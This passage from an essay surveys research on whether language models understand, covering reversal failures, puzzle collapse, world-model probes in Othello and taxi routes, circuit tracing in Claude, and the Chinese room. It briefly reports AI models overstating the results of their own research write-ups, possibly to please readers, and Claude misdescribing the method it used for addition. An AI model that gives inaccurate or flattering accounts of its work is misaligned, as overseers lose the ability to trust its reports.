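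Newer studies have reproduced the effect and partly explained it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, trained in the usual way, still reversed almost none of the facts. Training it to fill in hidden words raised its score to 45% on facts about invented celebrities, but only if the hidden words included the name it would later have to produce. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the failure to the order of words in training, rather than to a failure to understand that some relations have an inverse. In its experiments, training on facts in both orders almost removed the gap.

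The reversal curse is therefore good evidence about how models store facts during next-token training. It also shows a limit on functional understanding, because a model may know a fact and be unable to use it when a question reverses the order in which the model learned it. But it is poor evidence that the model doesn't grasp what "is" means.

### Towers of discs and an impossible river

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 and ten need 1,023. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to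 zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method made little difference.

Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a paper that named Claude as a co-author. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat that holds three people can't carry six or more pairs across under the rules. The tallest towers needed more moves than the models had room to write down. Models could write a short program to print the moves when Lawsen asked for one.

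Sceptics answered that the models were already failing the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs, where the 255-move solution fits easily within the output limit. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues re-ran both puzzles in July 2025. Their results support Lawsen on the river crossing, since the models could get more than 100 pairs across when given only solvable versions. On the Tower of Hanoi the results support the sceptics, because the models still had trouble at around eight discs.

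A model's accuracy can fall to zero while it is still reasoning, because small errors add up over many moves. If it gets each move right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing m moves without an error is pᵐ. For p = 0.999, that is 97% for five discs, 77% for eight, 36% for ten and practically zero for fifteen. A person writing out the 1,023 moves for ten discs by hand would probably make a mistake too. The calculation does not explain the most interesting result in the original paper, that the models cut their reasoning short.

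Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They asked the model for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. They also supplied the strategy, so we can't infer from the result whether the model could have found it. The result does show that a language model can apply the rule a million times if someone sets up a way to catch its mistakes.

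### Defining a concept and then misusing it

GPT-4o can explain that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When researchers asked it to fill a gap in a poem with that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. They then asked whether the word rhymed, and it said no. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) names this kind of failure after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

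The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they had to recognise examples of the concept, write some and edit others. The reported failure rates were 55% for recognising examples and 40% for each of the other tasks. The scale for recognising examples sets guessing at 100%, so the 55% rate means that the models misjudged slightly more than a quarter of the examples.

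The study uses these results as evidence that a fair test of a person may not be a fair test of a machine. Asking people for a definition works as an exam question only because those who can give one can usually apply it too.

People misapply concepts they can define more often than this argument suggests. The physicist Eric Mazur found that many of his Harvard students could recite Newton's third law, that two objects exert equal and opposite forces on each other, but believed that in a crash a heavy truck pushes harder on a small car than the car pushes back. This makes the models' failures look more human. But Mazur concluded that his students had not understood the law, and by the same standard a model that can define a concept but often misapplies it understands it only partly.

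Nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models. Rhyme would be a poor choice for a repeat, because it depends on sound and a text-only model has access only to spelling.

### Popcorn in a transparent bag

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 succeeded at tracking what others believe. Its success did not come only from memorised answers, but a model could learn the pattern of stories that test this without learning when the pattern applies.

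In 2023, Tomer Ullman tested altered versions of standard false-belief stories, in work that Keller and Eisenmann describe. In one standard story, somebody finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 solved many of the standard stories, but after a change like this it answered as if the person still held the false belief. Similarly, Max van Duijn and colleagues found that GPT-4 passed a harder story, about what one character thinks another believes, but did not always pass reworded versions of it.

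To answer the transparent-bag question correctly, a model has to work out that the person can see inside the bag, so they see popcorn and believe it is popcorn. A wrong answer doesn't reveal which of these steps failed. In 2025, Pi and colleagues found that many errors came from the step about seeing, not from a failure to represent beliefs. When they stated explicitly that the person could see the contents, many of the errors disappeared.

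Keller and Eisenmann report the explanation that models learn only from language and have never seen a transparent bag. This is not very convincing, because "transparent" means that you can see through something, a fact that comes up constantly in text. GPT-3.5 may well have learned this but failed to use it, since everything else in the story suggested the familiar answer. Pi and colleagues' hint doesn't show which explanation is right, because it both states the fact and draws attention to it. Asking the model separately whether people can see what is in a transparent bag would be a better test.

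Either way, Ullman's result is evidence that GPT-3.5 did not track beliefs reliably. Pi and colleagues' result suggests that models like it could do more than match the pattern of a story, because a model that did only that would have ignored the hint.

### Would someone who understood make these mistakes?

Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. They don't use what they know because the question sounds familiar and the name is nearly right. Irrelevant information also disrupts people's arithmetic. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), a forerunner of the kiwi test, cites research on the "disturbing effect" such information has on inattentive children.

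People who understand a problem can still fail an altered version of it, so the sceptics' argument works better as a claim about probabilities. Suppose a pupil who understands subtraction would wrongly subtract the small kiwis one time in 20, and a pupil who doesn't would do so half the time. The mistake is then ten times as likely from the pupil who doesn't understand. Seeing it is strong evidence, though not proof, that a pupil doesn't understand, because it cuts the odds that they do to a tenth of what they were.

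The strength of the evidence depends on how often people who understand the questions make the same mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect so much variation from a schoolchild who understood maths, but they report no results for schoolchildren. Without a human comparison, nobody can say how much of GPT-4o's 32-point drop is specific to machines. Careful adults would probably lose far less on the kiwi question, but they might well lose as much on the question about donated loaves.

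The correct answers on altered questions are evidence too. A system that turned every number into an operation would get all the kiwi questions wrong, but GPT-4o got nearly two-thirds of them right. GPT-4o often recognised irrelevant facts but did so unreliably, which would be a more accurate description than saying that it understood or didn't.

### Lacking an ability or failing to use it

Linguists and psychologists distinguish what a person is able to do from what the person does on a particular occasion. A driver who stalls during a driving test, for example, may still know how to use the clutch. To tell whether a model lacks an ability or fails to use it, researchers can look for a change that removes the failure and check whether that change gave the model anything new.

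| Failure | What removes much of it | What this gives the model |
|---|---|---|
| Counting an irrelevant fact | Strengthening certain parts of the network | No new information about the problem |
| Not reversing a learned fact | Putting the fact in the prompt | The fact, but not the inference |
| Errors in long puzzles | Asking for one move at a time and taking votes | A strategy and a way to catch slips |
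| Missing what a transparent bag reveals | Saying that the person can see inside | A fact that the model may already have had |

The clearest case of an unused ability comes from Qu and Gomes. They doubled the output of 134 of Llama's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. This corrected 51% of the answers that Llama had got wrong because of a tempting clause. Doubling a similar number of randomly chosen heads elsewhere in the network corrected 19%, so some of the wrong answers were easy to change. But the difference is large, and the edit added no information about the questions, so Llama must already have been able to answer many of them correctly.

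That result counts against the explanation that the model had only ever matched patterns, but it is less reassuring to anyone who has to rely on the model. If a mechanic knows that wheel nuts need tightening but forgets whenever a customer mentions the weather, some wheels will still come loose. An ability that fails when someone adds an irrelevant remark is a weaker form of functional understanding.

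### Were failures that disappear ever evidence?

GPT-3.5's mistake about the popcorn remains evidence about GPT-3.5, even if later models answer correctly. Likewise, a child who fails a false-belief story at three and passes it at five has learned something in between.

The transparent-bag mistake was much weaker evidence about language models in general than about the model that made it. To show that one model's failure reflects a permanent limit, a sceptic needs a reason why further training couldn't remove it. The reversal curse comes closest to providing one, because researchers traced it to the way models learn and reproduced it in 2026 by training a newer model the same way. Nobody identified anything about language models that would make the transparent-bag mistake permanent.

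A failure may disappear because the model has improved generally, or because its developers trained it on that kind of question, as the researchers did when they taught BERT not to rely on shared words. To find out which, testers need an alteration that the developers did not anticipate. GPT-5's results are consistent with the second explanation, because the model did well on the well-known change of names and numbers but less well on a change of story, although the way Singh and colleagues selected their questions exaggerates the difference.

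There doesn't seem to be a published result for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on any of the tests described here. Given their success at harder mathematics, they would probably do better than GPT-4o on the kiwi questions, but the tests exist because a model can solve hard problems and still fail easy ones.

Sceptics who keep looking for a question that a model gets wrong will always find one, as they would with any person. A failure is stronger evidence against understanding when somebody predicted it from a theory of what the model lacks, or when it occurs in a random sample of ordinary questions.

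### An unfinished research task

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported a different kind of failure in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

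Failing to invent a good training method is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, since most people who understand the subject couldn't invent one either. The models' overstated write-ups are stronger evidence, because a researcher who understands an experiment should be able to say what it found. But competent people also overstate their results when they want to impress, and post-training may teach models to write reports that please the reader. Showing a model the same report as someone else's work, and asking whether the data support it, would help to show whether the model misunderstood the result or reported it dishonestly.

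Two newer models already had information about the human method. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so contamination doesn't guarantee success on a long practical problem.

### Is uneven ability a lasting finding?

Particular failures have appeared and disappeared since 2023, but models' abilities have remained uneven. GPT-4o answered 95% of a set of school maths questions correctly, but lost a third of those marks when irrelevant remarks were added to the questions. In late 2026, leading models could do research calculations in physics but could barely put a dish into a dishwasher.

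People's abilities are uneven too, and a physics professor may be a terrible driver. But human abilities go together in ways that teachers and employers have learned to expect, and nobody expects the professor to be misled by an irrelevant detail about the size of a kiwi in an arithmetic problem. Models differ in that their success on a difficult task is a poor guide to which easier ones they will fail.

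The way developers train models may explain much of this pattern. Models are strongest where they have a lot of text to learn from or where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. They are weaker where people seldom write down what they do, as with loading a dishwasher, or where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good, as with choosing a research direction. If this explanation is right, the gaps should shrink wherever developers find new ways to give models practice and feedback, and remain wide elsewhere. It does not obviously explain the failure on the kiwi problem, since a computer can easily check that answer.

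Uneven performance counts against treating functional understanding as a single thing that a model either has or lacks, but it doesn't show that models lack such understanding altogether. A driving examiner can judge a learner from one short drive, but testers still have to check many of a language model's abilities one by one.

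## Do models represent the things they talk about?

Two computer systems can give the same answers by different means, just as two people on a breakdown helpline can give a motorist the same advice, one by reading it from a card and the other by working it out.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote that a language model's text isn't based on a model of the world. This objection is about how the text is produced, so it could be true even if every sentence were correct. A world model here means an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which the system uses to produce its answers. To test the objection, researchers have to find such a representation inside the network and show that the network uses it.

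Keller and Eisenmann borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system covers the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Engineers chose a language model's training goal and understand its hardware, but they have to discover the procedure it follows because they didn't write it.

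### An Othello board that the network never saw

The best-known search for a world model used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Working out the state of the board from a list of moves therefore requires keeping track of which discs have changed colour.

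*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3 and C5, and the network learned to predict the next one. It received no rules and no pictures of the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second network, trained without any of the games that open with C5 (about a quarter of all possible games), still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain its success.

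They then looked for the board with probes. For each square, a probe took the 512 numbers that describe the network's activity at one layer and guessed whether the square was empty, black or white. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a score for each option:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂x₅₁₂ + b

Here the x's are the network's activity, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. It picks the option with the highest score. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% they misclassified on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of processing misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

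A probe's success shows only that information about the board is present. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe might learn to do this itself, rather than reading a board the network had worked out. The same probes did badly on an untrained network, which makes this less likely. The information might also have no effect on the network's predictions.

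Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its representation of the board by editing that representation. They chose a square in a game in progress and changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour there. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also drew on unedited activity and partly undid the change. They then let the network finish its prediction and compared its top predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were seven legal moves, for example, they used the network's top seven.

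The edit reduced the average number of errors in the network's choices, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the legal moves for those boards from any training game, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from the state of the squares.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work after all if they classify discs by whose turn it is instead of by colour. The network predicts moves for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time, compared with only 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

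The edit also became much simpler:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the network's activity, v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the strength of the edit. Adding αv at each layer reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when the edit changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when it removed a disc.

A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can't replay a game of Othello, and its success is better evidence that the network itself computes the state of the board. Li and colleagues' earlier linear probes failed because they looked for the wrong categories, which is a warning against concluding from a failed probe that a network has no simple representation of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features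 of the board.

The board doesn't explain everything the network does. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests the network was using more than one method.

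### What researchers have found inside Claude

An Othello network deals with 60 possible moves and one small board, but in a model trained on ordinary text, researchers don't know in advance what to probe for. One solution is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a list of millions. Researchers then look at which texts activate each feature.

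*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. It also affected what the model wrote. When researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

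In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features influence one another in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute model that approximates its calculations and is easier to inspect, used it to map the chain of features behind an answer, and tested the chain by editing those features in the original model.

Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Alongside this two-step route, Claude also used a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which may exist because the two cities often appear together.

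Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended with "habit". Claude produces one token at a time, but the calculation behind each token can include a word that comes later in the line.

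Claude's method of adding 36 and 59 was less like a person's. As Beckmann and Queloz describe it, one mechanism estimated the sum at roughly 92, another computed that it ended in 95, and a third computed that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method schools teach and people usually describe in writing, but it isn't the one the researchers found inside the model.

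People also give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer, so the false explanation doesn't show that Claude can't add. But it limits what anyone can learn by the method Bubeck recommends, questioning the model. Claude's explanation shows that it can describe the school method correctly, but not which method it used.

The couplet and capital examples show that Claude can work this way, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among those successes. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

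### Good directions from an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the best-known evidence against models representing what they talk about. They trained transformers on directions for taxi trips through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each trip listed a start, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "south-west". One model learned from the shortest routes, another from slight variations on them and a third from routes that wandered at random.

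The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal. The first model found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from that model's activity in 91% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues argue that making legal moves is too easy a test. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

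They therefore used a test based on longer sequences. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, any series of turns that is legal for one is legal for the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. Out of a perfect score of 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50.

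Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the third model's routes implied. It contained streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few random errors could produce such a map, they added errors to correct routes at random, at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan.

The problem appeared in practice when the models had to take detours. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it had rated least likely, always making sure the destination could still be reached. With no detours, 99% of the first model's trips were valid. That fell to 66% when they replaced 1% of turns, 6% when they replaced 10%, and zero when they replaced half.

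The drop to 66% probably means that a single forced turn made the model fail nearly every trip in which it occurred. The training trips were about 40 turns long. If the test trips were similar, a 1% chance of a forced turn at each step would leave 67% of trips (0.99⁴⁰) without one.

The same paper applied the idea to ordinary language models with puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored only 0.21 on this test.

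### A correct map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas could identify nearly every intersection from the internal activity of the model trained on random wandering. They also "moved" the taxi by subtracting the feature for its current intersection and adding the feature for another one near the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the right turn for the new location in more than half the trials.

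The network also represented the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues supplied the feature for an intersection and then a turn, the feature that increased most was the one for the correct next intersection for 77% of streets. A separate "compass" represented the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places.

The model's internal map is accurate, but the model can lose track of the taxi's position on it, which would explain the strange routes. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections largely within 244 dimensions, so their features overlap. On long trips, the signal for the taxi's location can become weaker than the signal for another intersection, and the model may then choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The trips used to draw the map typically started 32 moves from their destination,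 compared with nine for the training trips.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the model's signal for the correct location throughout each trip. The success rate on trips with heavy detours rose from 63% to 72%, and the score for accepting the same continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing track of its location was therefore part of the model's problem, but 28% of the detour trips still failed.

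This defence doesn't extend to the other two models. The table combines Vafa and colleagues' scores for accepting the same continuations with Beckmann and colleagues' measurements:

| Training trips | Same continuations (1 is perfect) | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered by a probe | Success with heavy detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 13% | 24% | 0% |
| Varied shortest routes | 0.05 | 17% | 12% | 0.2% |
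| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89% | 63% |

An intersection counts as reliably identified if a simple method recognises it at least 90% of the time. This is stricter than Vafa and colleagues' measure, the average accuracy of a probe. By the stricter measure, the two models trained on shortest routes have poor maps, as they concluded, but both models have a working compass.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. A network trained on random games coped with forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Shortest routes and expert games rarely show what happens after a mistake. Much of what people write has the same gap. A repair manual, for example, seldom describes what happens if someone does the steps in the wrong order. Training models to recover from their own mistakes could help fill this gap.

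### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling apples and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits would learn anything like Newton's law:

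F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The transformer was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems and predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then gave it a small amount of training to predict the force on a planet, a new task. They reasoned that a system already representing masses and distances should learn this easily and apply the same law everywhere.

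The transformer predicted the forces badly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions, and found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. One formula had the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison was somewhat unfair. The transformer was given only positions, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer had little chance of working out that mass. But a system that used Newton's law with a guessed mass would still have made the force weaken with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas did so.

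*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant bins. The transformer learned only a rough map of space, which lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate gravity.

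Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead. They also added small errors to the training positions, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. With 100 past positions to work from, the network's activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt,

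next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A network given only two positions can't trace out an ellipse, so it has to calculate the acceleration, which the force determines. The formula also makes the result less surprising, because rearranging it gives the acceleration from the two input positions and the next one. A probe could therefore find the force in any network that predicts accurately and retains its inputs. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't edit the network's representation of the force to see whether the predicted orbit changed. Their simulations were also simpler, with the same gravitational pull from the sun in each one.

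The network with the longer history made better predictions, although it encoded the force less precisely. It also had a model of the world, since planets do move in ellipses. A system that fails to learn Newton's law lacks a particular explanation of the orbits, but it may still represent them correctly, as Kepler did.

### A collection of shortcuts

Vafa and colleagues conclude from the orbits that their transformer behaves as if it had many narrow rules, each suited to a particular task, rather than one general law. On this reading, a model can do very well on familiar cases because it has a shortcut for nearly all of them. It fails when no shortcut covers a case, and its success on one kind of case is unrelated to its success on another.

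They found further support in Othello. They took networks that predicted moves well and trained them briefly to report the whole board. The reported boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks seemed to treat different boards as the same if the boards allowed the same legal moves.

This result need not conflict with the near-perfect probes of Nanda and colleagues, because the two experiments measured different things. The probes showed that a trained network represents the board, and the edits showed that it uses that representation to choose moves. The later test examined what networks rely on when they learn a new task from a few examples. A network could represent the whole board and still learn the new task mainly from whatever had been most useful for predicting moves.

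Such grouping can coexist with an accurate map, as it did in the taxi model. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar features. This similarity helped when the model mistook one intersection for another, because a turn that was legal at one was often legal at the other.

### What each kind of understanding requires inside a network

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding according to what a network connects:

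| Tier | What the network must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that unites different descriptions of one thing and affects the output | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, or a representation that changes as the facts change | Dallas and Texas, or the Othello board |
| Principled | A compact procedure that gives the right answer for a whole class of cases | Addition on a circle |

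The last example comes from a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 is 13 because 126 is one full turn plus 13. At first the model memorised the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

Researchers who examined the network found that it had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. For a sum a + b, it gave each possible answer c a score based on

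cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is the number of times the angle goes round while c goes round the clock once. The score is highest when c is correct, but a single value of k doesn't separate the right answer clearly from all the wrong ones. Here is how three possible answers to 55 + 71 would score with k = 1 and k = 20:

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
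| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

For each value of k, a wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one, but the total score is clearly highest for 13. The real network combined five values of k. It learned this method only when training penalised large parameters, which discouraged memorising individual sums. Beckmann and Queloz count the result as principled understanding because one procedure replaced thousands of separate facts.

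The taxi model trained on random routes belongs in the middle tier, since it represents the streets and updates the taxi's location. The orbit models are harder to place because the top tier seems to come in degrees. An ellipse is a principle of a kind, since it unites all the positions of one planet, but Newton's law unites the orbits of all planets and much else.

A sceptic could accept all these findings and still deny that a network's features refer to anything. The Othello network learned from games that a computer generated at random, so there was no physical board for its features to be about. The tiers concern only functional understanding.

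### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz argue that training gives a language model many mechanisms for the same task, from memorised text to general procedures. These run in parallel, and the model's answer depends on their combined effect. This differs from the usual picture of understanding, in which someone grasps a principle once and applies it from then on.

Claude's addition is one example, and its recall of facts is another. When Claude completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make several sports more likely. Separately, the name makes "basketball" more likely and the other sports less likely. The two routes are independent, and both make the right answer more likely.

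Researchers can partly separate the better mechanisms from the worse ones. Beckmann and Queloz cite a study that removed the parts of a model that matter only for a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

They accept that people use shortcuts too, but think people are better at noticing a shortcut and overruling it with a principle. They also thought models had difficulty working out new principles after training, and cited early versions of the ARC tests as evidence. The 2026 scores on ARC-AGI-3 have weakened that argument.

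The greater difficulty is that a model can contain the right procedure and still give the wrong answer. Consider the argument "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. So some apples are institutions." The premises are absurd, but the conclusion follows if apples exist. Researchers found a mechanism that processes the logical form of such arguments correctly, but mechanisms that respond to content can outweigh it. A model is therefore more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than one about apples and institutions.

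This would also explain why Qu and Gomes could correct half of Llama's mistakes on questions with a tempting clause by strengthening some of its attention heads. If those heads were part of a sound procedure that a shortcut was overriding, strengthening their output would let the procedure determine the answer more often.

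## Does understanding require intention, accountability or consciousness?

Some sceptics would deny that a language model understood anything even if it never gave another wrong answer and researchers found a sound procedure behind every reply. They think understanding requires something no performance can demonstrate, such as an intention to communicate, responsibility for what one says, or conscious experience.

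### A man who answers in Chinese

The most famous argument of this kind began as a response to a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most people can tell that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer from stored information about restaurants, and some researchers said that it literally understood the stories.

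In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with instructions in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the first batch is background information about restaurants, the second is a story and the third is a list of questions, and the symbols he passes back are the answers. Even if the instructions are so good that his answers match a native speaker's, he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

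The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything running it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle used the name "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (1990), he separated this view from the claim that machines can think. He accepted that claim, because he regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, but he denied that a machine could think just by running a program.

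The Chinese room argument assumes that the man in the room gives perfect answers, so, as *AI prediction case study 3* points out, it puts no limit on what AI can do. No proof a model writes or exam it passes can count against the argument, so critics have to attack its reasoning.

### Three replies and Searle's answers

The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions, the symbols and the scratch paper. He doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not know the Chinese word for "hamburger". The only reason to say that some subsystem inside him understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He added that a stomach also processes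 information, in a sense, and nobody thinks stomachs understand anything.

The stomach is a poor comparison, because anyone who invented a code to turn its states into answers about a story would already have to know the answers. Searle's claim about memorising the system is also open to challenge, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. In an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, part of someone's brain solves the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although the person has never learned such mathematics.

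The philosopher David Cole asked what would happen if people outside the room wrote "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" in Chinese. The answers wouldn't describe Searle. If anyone understands the questions, it is a speaker with different memories and opinions. The running program creates this speaker, much as a games console creates a character. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about whether that speaker understands it. This version, called the virtual mind reply, is the hardest to answer, although it doesn't establish that such a speaker exists.

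According to the robot reply, a computer in a closed room understands nothing, but it could understand if it had a camera, arms and legs. Searle answered that anyone who says this has already conceded that a program isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and just matches shapes. He would presumably say the same of the language models that controlled a humanoid robot in 2026. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had tried only one way of connecting symbols with the world, through a little man in the robot's head. Its failure doesn't show that every other way would fail.

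In the brain simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaced the computer with a network of water pipes whose valves a man opens and closes by following instructions. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states.

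This answer relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand, whereas in the original room Searle can appeal to his own ignorance of Chinese. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged that intuition by imagining surgeons who replace a person's brain cells with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view would eventually stop meaning anything by it, and no friend or doctor could tell when this happened.

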